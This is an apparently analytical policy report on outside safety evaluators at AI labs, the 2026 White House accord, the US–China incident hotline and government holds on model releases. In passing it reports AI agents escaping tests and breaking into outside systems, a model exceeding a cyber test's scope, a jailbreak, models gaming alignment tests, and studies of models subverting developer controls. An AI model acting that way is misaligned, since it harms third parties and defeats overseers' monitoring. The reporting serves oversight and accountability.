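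| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | METR's own conclusions; Anthropic can redact some evidence | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Transluce's own report; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

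Apollo Research is sending six people, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they work full-time, they will put in about two person-years, or four times what METR put into its first long assessment at Anthropic. They will look at whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

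METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and plans another assessment of its monitoring. Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI examine the inner workings of its models, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

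Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They can't publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it refused.

Access to staff matters because a worried employee is often the quickest way to find a problem. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four outside assessors could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the field does not yet have standards for this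 work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

As of December, OpenAI had delivered a pilot program without the employee-like access Altman had promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI may still keep his promise, and Transluce expects broader access for a follow-up in early 2027.

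OpenAI had already signaled some of its conditions in September, when it published principles that included time to fix problems before an assessor made them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is standard practice with security flaws, because an attacker can use a flaw that the company hasn't repaired. The delay needs a limit, though, or a company could use it to bury a finding.

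### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk

The first of METR's two October reports shows how much an outside review can add even without employee-like access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR had agreed to the review before the new arrangement, so the reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

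The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

Agreement on these grounds does not last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe covertly. If it is able, there is a 20% chance that it is misaligned enough to try, and if it tries, a 50% chance that monitoring fails to stop it. The risk is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.2%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to do it, and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%. To get back to 0.2%, the company would have to cut the risk by a factor of 25 through better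 alignment or monitoring.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their overall verdict didn't change, since it rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, but the safeguards looked less able to keep the models safe once those limits disappear. The public could not have learned this on its own and still can't judge the examples.

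METR's other October report found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's longer assessment tested how far Anthropic's offer went by measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

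Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other developers. That worry is sensible for a company that wants the field to slow down, but it also suits Anthropic's interest in protecting its trade secrets. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about its significance.

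In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling of progress, so the possibility that the figure was above two was worth disclosing to the public.

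### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no and objects most strongly to METR's personal ties to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such connections would have to withdraw from an audit.

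METR also has financial ties to Anthropic's investors. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, gets most of its funds from those investors. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it financed the organization METR split off from. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

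METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It lists many donors, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in its assessments. It no longer takes donations from employees of frontier labs, which an earlier policy allowed within limits. METR's founder explained that earlier policy in a forum post under the name elizabethbarnes and conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

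The concern about free tokens is harder to dismiss. METR can't test a model without access to it, which only the lab can provide. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which saves it a lot of money, and a lab that felt badly treated could stop supplying them.

METR's best defense is its record of criticizing Anthropic. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would hardly have called the company's argument "far from adequate" or written that its models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold by July. This evidence is good but incomplete, because friends can criticize each other's work and still share assumptions that neither questions. Using evaluators with different backgrounds would reduce this problem more than stricter rules about donations would.

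In September more than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and several evaluators, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for this variety. The signatories also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the labs they assess, and to get protection from retaliation, access like that of senior risk staff, and private conversations with employees. OpenAI's pilots clearly fall short on the last two. Evaluators without social ties to a lab may still have commercial ones, and the condition on other business could be a problem for Anthropic's choice of Accenture, which earns money partly by helping companies deploy AI.

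Size is a simpler problem. METR has about 35 employees, by the figure Gyges cites, and is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Other ways to organize the checks

Governments could do the testing. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a cyber test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute doesn't need Anthropic's money or goodwill to survive, and its findings were embarrassing enough for the company to publish its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But public testers make mistakes too, as the institute did when it deliberately left internet access on during the test. They also depend on the labs for access to models, and most of the developers that promised it at Bletchley were slow to provide it.

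Using licensed auditors would be closer to how company accounts are audited. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a law requiring large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient one. This would address much of what Gyges objects to, and it is stricter than Anthropic's voluntary practice, since the company chose METR and Accenture itself.

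Labs could also pay into a common fund that hires evaluators. A lab would then gain nothing by threatening to withhold payment from an evaluator who criticized it. A voluntary fund would still depend on the industry as a whole, which might prefer lenient evaluators, so contributions would probably have to be compulsory.

None of this gives evaluators a standard to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, but there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game the test. Evaluators must therefore rely on judgment, and outsiders need to see the evidence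 to tell whether that judgment is sound. Redactions therefore do more harm here than in an ordinary audit.

### Access without the power to stop a release

None of the published arrangements lets an evaluator block a release or halt a training run. In the two-lab example, evaluators raise q, the chance of detection. If they raise it from 10% to 90%, the penalty F has to exceed only about 1.1 to deter racing, instead of 10. Evaluators can't replace the penalty, though, because if F is only 0.8, racing is still worth it even when detection is certain.

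Timing also weakens these evaluations. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report covered models from mid-July but were not published until October and November. If METR had found the risk unacceptable, Anthropic would already have been running those models for three months. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a concern. OpenAI's pilots are not continuous, since they last only six weeks or four months.

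Under its arrangement with OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. This is useful because a warning could reach people who can overrule the chief executive. They don't have to act on it, however, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

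This doesn't mean evaluators should have a veto. A veto would let a small nonprofit that answers to no voters or shareholders decide whether one of the world's most valuable companies could sell its products. Bank supervisors, by contrast, answer to the government and the courts. A veto would also give the company a much stronger reason to choose a friendly evaluator. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation. Such a law could leave the decision to a regulator and require the evaluators to report to the regulator early enough for it to prevent a release.

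## The White House accord of September 2026 and talks between governments

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their most capable models, bring in outside auditors and have their boards oversee the results. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The official text, which Trump published on Truth Social, has one page of terms and one page of signatures.

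*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's preferred name for AI. On the same day, he signed an executive order replacing the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord therefore applies to the frontier models that companies train today, as well as to the far more capable systems that OpenAI's leaders meant when they wrote about superintelligence in 2023.

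In the accord, Google and SpaceXAI promised outside checks. This was a real step for both companies, because Musk and Hassabis had earlier endorsed Amodei's essay without promising to admit any evaluators. Earlier that month, Huang had opposed slowing development, but he could sign without changing his mind because the accord sets no limit on its pace.

### The four undertakings

The companies first promised internal controls. They are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They are also to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This is the strictest promise in the accord, since a single escaped agent would break it, and it follows incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic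 and Meta. By covering training, the accord improves on plans like Google DeepMind's, which ties misuse safeguards to external release. But Mascellino does not list automated AI research, the danger that led lab employees to call for pacing in July, among the risks covered.

Each company also promised an internal team to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed. A team assigned to look for unmonitored tests might have noticed the ones that led to OpenAI's July breach. It would also need enough authority to make executives listen. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

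The third promise is to have an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assess whether the controls are working. A company can apparently choose either one, though they do different jobs. An auditor might confirm that the company runs its monitoring software every day, while an evaluator might test the software with attacks and find that it misses half of them.

Finally, an independent committee of the board is to receive reports from everyone involved, including the outside auditor, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. This lets the board learn of problems without relying on the chief executive. How well it works depends on who chooses the directors. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who challenged him.

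Banks organize risk management in much the same way, with one group running the controls, another checking them and the board overseeing both. The accord therefore deals with governance, the area where SaferAI found the most room for improvement.

Layers of checking help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a company's controls miss 10% of serious problems, and the internal team and the outside auditor each miss half of what reaches them. If their failures are independent, 2.5% of serious problems (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) get past all three. If the team and the auditor rely on the same incomplete logs as the controls, the figure could be close to 10%. The board committee won't reduce it further, because it learns only what the others report.

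### What the companies can be held to

Outsiders could easily check whether Meta has hired an auditor or SpaceXAI has set up a board committee. They would find it harder to judge whether a company's controls operate "as intended", because the company decides what the controls are meant to do. The accord also sets no deadline, so a signatory that still has no auditor in September 2027 could say it is still looking for a suitable one.

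The accord has no capability threshold either. The advantage is that its duties apply to every frontier model, so a company cannot escape them by deciding that a model falls just short of a threshold. But no test result obliges a company to hold a model back. Suppose the red team is still getting weapons advice out of Heron, the fictional model from earlier. The internal team reports the problem, the auditor confirms it and the board committee tells the company to fix it. The company could still release Heron while it works on the fix, and train Heron's successor too.

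The independent checks are the accord's best feature, though its standard for them is loose. OpenAI counts pilots as short as six weeks toward meeting that standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. Congress addressed the same problem in accounting in 2002, after the Enron scandal, by creating a board that inspects accounting firms and can punish them. No equivalent body oversees AI evaluators, and under the accord they report to the company's own board rather than to the public.

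Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements and nobody is responsible for enforcing it. Other laws might still apply in limited cases. A company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor could face a claim for deceiving consumers, but one that quietly let its audits lapse would be much less likely to face one.

Nothing prevents a company from leaving the accord, and a new president could lose interest in it. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The accord is no more durable than that order was. Its survival depends on each signatory still believing that leaving would look worse than staying.

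All six companies could keep every commitment and still race to develop AI as fast as they can, and the auditors would have no violation to find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually lead to shared limits. The president's approval of these meetings may reassure the companies about antitrust law, but it gives them little legal protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval did not excuse oil companies from the Sherman Act.

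### The argument over self-policing

The administration prefers cooperation to regulation, a position Vice President JD Vance argued for that day, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On this view, the people who build the models understand them best and should be accountable for them.

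Speed is the best argument for the accord. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Trump got six companies to agree within weeks of the alarming disclosures, without waiting for Congress or China. But the accord sets no deadline for acting on it, which reduces this advantage.

The administration can also point to the accord's acknowledgement that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, though the companies committed to them regardless. Starting with voluntary commitments would be sensible, because legislators could see which kinds of audit worked before requiring them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a similar sequence for voluntary standards, or soft law. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* argues that these standards were never meant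 to be permanent, and that treating them as permanent leads to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

Attendees disagreed about whether anything should follow the accord. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start" and explained that it was "an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). But Basu writes that Sacks treated the accord as if it had done all that was needed. If Sacks is right about the administration's intentions, the clause about future laws means very little.

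Critics can also object to the circumstances of the accord. In Basu's account, Washington's official response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far was to let companies regulate themselves, including several where the failures occurred. Trump also used the occasion to back more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. An administration can want both more computing power and better safeguards, but more computing power allows faster development, while the safeguards depend on the companies' goodwill.

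Anyone can read the accord, which makes it better in one respect than its immediate predecessor, another voluntary framework that the White House and leading AI companies agreed on in August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government had not made the August framework's rules public and that smaller labs were unhappy about it.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board that inspects accounting firms, so he knows one answer to Desai's question. But a director of national intelligence does not ordinarily have the power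 to fine a company or stop a release, so the force would need other agencies or new laws to enforce the accord.

### Federal bills and the companies' positions

On the day of the signing, one senator's objection stopped a Senate bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no member objects, so a single objection does not show how a majority would have voted. The ordinary route is slower and usually takes 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, which would require support from both parties.

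OpenAI has backed a federal proposal, the FRONTIER bill. A company risks little by supporting a bill that is far from becoming law, so how it responds to one that is about to become law is better evidence. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and after legislators amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

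Three of the six signatories had opposed a bill that would have required them to do something they later promised to do voluntarily. They had other reasons for opposing it, including its liability rules, and OpenAI argued that such regulation belonged at the federal level. A company may also believe that audits are useful but that requiring them by law would be premature in a field without auditing standards. Still, when a company opposes making its own promise enforceable, outsiders have reason to wonder whether it wants to be able to abandon that promise.

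The companies' more recent positions are closer together. Anthropic wants compulsory independent evaluators and Hassabis wants an American-led standards body. Altman is ready to start without a law but may still want one. All six signed the clause that allows for later laws, but it does not commit them to supporting any particular bill.

Political spending also helps show what the companies and their leaders want because, unlike a statement of support, it costs them money. Leading the Future, a political fund that prefers one national policy to separate state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In September 2025, Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main fund supporting Trump. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First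 Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. The two sides funded different outcomes, although Brockman and Amodei later signed the same accord. None of this proves that a donation influenced the accord.

In early December, companies still had no general federal law on frontier safety to follow. On 2 December, *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argued that Congress must act decisively and not leave the matter to the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. They are right that the responsibility is federal, since California cannot negotiate with China, but the content of a federal law matters just as much. The White House has recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge such laws in court. If Congress overrode SB 53 without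 replacing it, companies would lose their legal duty to follow their published plans and would be left mainly with the accord.

### A hotline with China

An agreement between governments can require them to share information or to limit what their companies build. The AI incident hotline that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is an agreement to share information.

The Hugging Face breach made it plausible that an American lab's agents could escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company's network. Officials in Beijing might reasonably take such a break-in for an attack by the US government. A call within hours, with technical details that let the Chinese engineers shut the agents out, could prevent further damage and retaliation.

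But the US government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI itself took about a week to raise the alarm over that breach. None of the accord's four undertakings requires a company to notify the government of an incident. California requires companies to report serious incidents, but the state office that receives those reports is not on the hotline. The hotline would be much more useful if companies had a federal duty to report serious incidents quickly.

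A hotline also depends on someone answering it. Governments are most tempted to refuse contact when they are angry, which is also when a hotline matters most. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but it did not reduce either side's weapons. Their first agreement to cap long-range missiles came in 1972. It worked partly because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Governments have no equally simple way to count AI training runs or measure how much an algorithm has improved.

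Sharing information could still make a limit more likely. In the shared-disaster version of the two-lab example, a lab loses by racing against a restrained rival if its own expected damage exceeds 1, the difference between 4 and 3. Likewise, if reports of serious incidents convince both governments that the expected damage exceeds the gain from racing, each has more reason to want a limit, provided it trusts the other to comply. The hotline can provide evidence of the danger, but not of whether either government is complying.

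### China's position and the proposed G20 compact

On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such calls despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. His refusal is consistent with the administration's case for the accord, which applies to American companies without waiting for an agreement abroad. It is harder to reconcile with the argument that American labs cannot slow down because China won't, since the administration cannot know what China would accept without asking.

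China's public proposals emphasize cooperation and wider access to AI. In July 2025 it published a global action plan on AI governance and proposed an international organization for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. The plan includes safety testing and sharing information about risks. It sets no limit on the pace of frontier development, but does not rule out slowing down. Beijing has accepted at least one restriction on how countries use AI. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections or restrict what either country could build.

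Britain has proposed bringing more countries in through a compact among the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China. This would reach most of the countries where frontier developers are based, and a smaller country might find it easier to join a common arrangement than to choose between the two rivals. However, the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors or power to punish members. The United States holds its presidency in 2026, so Trump's reluctance is an immediate obstacle. Britain takes over in 2027 and will then have more control over the agenda.

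A compact to exchange incident reports could work within those limits. A compact that restricted development would have to define what it restricted, give someone access to data centers in every member country that trains frontier models, and settle what happens when a member refuses. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Team Human, a new public movement that already demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

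## When the US government asked labs to hold back

Many of the labs' offers to slow down depend on government action, so it matters how they responded when the government acted. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't oblige companies to hold anything back, but earlier that year the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third. In the fall, it reportedly asked both companies to pause research on cryptography, the codes that protect data online.

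| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Cryptography research (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | No access for foreign nationals | A first release to approved customers only | A pause, with any further work left to a small team |
| Legal basis | Export controls | None; a White House request | None reported |
| Response | Complied the same day, under protest | Complied, but objected to making this the normal process | Restricted access to the findings; no public word on a pause |
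| Duration | 18 days | About two weeks | Unknown |
| Outcome | The government withdrew the order | Full release on 9 July | Unclear; the National Security Agency disputes the reports |

### Two holds in June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The law firm calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans.

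Commerce did not explain its security concern in the letter. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic said it had seen the method used to find a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that if the government recalled models on such grounds, almost no lab could release a new one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government had not published its order, so outsiders can't judge whether that argument is fair. Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce later let some trusted partners use the models and ended the restrictions on 30 June.

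Anthropic's compliance is weak evidence of restraint, since companies that defy export controls risk heavy penalties. Its position on the government's powers is more informative. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. A lab could use such conditions to reject every real intervention as badly designed, but in this case Anthropic obeyed before it objected.

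Less than two weeks later, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer.

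OpenAI's agreement looks like better evidence than Anthropic's because OpenAI was formally free to refuse, though it had just watched the government force a competitor to withdraw its best models and could reasonably fear the same. The request probably came from a new executive order that set up "voluntary" reviews of new models, and The Decoder doubts how voluntary they are. OpenAI also gave a commercial reason for agreeing, calling it "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", according to Cybersecurity Dive. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. DW reports that the White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) covered the full release on 9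 July.

Both holds restricted who could use a finished model, so a lab could accept every such request and still train the next model at full speed.

The government may have held back other models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", but gives no names, dates or reasons. The NSA may well be the federal agency best equipped to vet models, but doing so in secret makes the labs' own record harder to judge. If a lab delays a model and cites safety, outsiders can't tell whether it chose to wait or the government told it to.

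### The cryptography request

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further research confined to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the NSA. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the labs to pause, but says it is unclear whether all of them did.

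Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA disputed this account. The agency could truthfully say it isn't slowing AI and still have asked for a pause in one small field, so the exact request remains uncertain.

VandeHei says that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had already been telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation privately since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected. On 2 December the government announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and urged a faster move to newer standards. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two official notices from that day. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one, while the NSA and two other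 federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in the other. Both notices could be right if the danger is serious but not yet close.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Anthropic (2026) lists what the companies had done and what they planned:

- They had reported the findings to the government "promptly" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.
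- They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
- They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.
- They were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- They would move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

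The companies did not promise to pause, and did not mention that anyone had asked them to. The NSA reportedly wanted to limit who could look for new findings, which restricting access to existing ones does not do. The companies also defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which suggests they meant to continue at least that work. They have a good reason to continue it, because a lab finds out whether a model can break codes by having it try. A complete pause would leave the lab unable to tell how dangerous its next model was.

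Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic's cryptography statement says, and doesn't* (2026) goes through the statement sentence by sentence and finds that readers have to take much of it on trust. For example, the companies wrote that they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they are withholding the dates that would show this, possibly for good security reasons. Their plan to change their own systems is the easiest commitment to hold them to because it has a deadline.

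If the reports are accurate, the NSA's request came unusually close to meeting the conditions under which labs say they could slow down. A government approached the two leading rivals about the same research, so neither would have lost ground to the other by agreeing. But it made the request in secret, and nobody has described any way to check compliance. It also had no control over Chinese labs, and the companies noted in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Outsiders don't know whether the companies accepted the request, negotiated it down or ignored it, so the episode isn't yet evidence for or against them.

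### The case against slowing the research

To support their position, the companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between labs, security agencies and researchers. She also thinks people who discover a threat to systems in use should disclose it carefully, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing down discovery itself.

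Goldwasser gives two reasons. First, cryptography became trustworthy through decades of open research in which experts tried to break each other's systems, so less research would mean less reason to trust the systems that survive. Second, nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs, so a pause by legitimate researchers would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her reasoning doesn't depend on that.

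The second reason is weaker if an adversary would steal the research than if it would make the discovery independently. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the labs' work. Suppose an adversary would need two years to find a weakness alone, but only six months if it could steal a lab's notes. If the lab never did the research, defenders would gain up to eighteen months to replace their systems. If the adversary would find the weakness alone in six months anyway, the pause would gain no time and defenders would lose their warning. Whether to pause therefore depends on how far behind the adversary is and how well the lab guards its notes, and the public doesn't know either.

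The events of December partly support Goldwasser, because the labs' research led to a public warning and gave defenders a reason to hurry. It is less clear whether the labs should look for further weaknesses once everyone knows they have to move. Her argument for open scrutiny is also hard to apply to research that two companies do in private and don't publish. A small team working with the NSA, if that is what the agency asked for, would have slowed the research without ending it.

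### The Pentagon dispute

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

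After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain in March 2026, under two laws. President Trump banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures in March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as saying that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called her decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors. In August Lin ruled for Anthropic again. Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety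 refusals* reports her finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and penalized it without proper process. She struck down one of the two designations and blocked the wider ban and the order to contractors.

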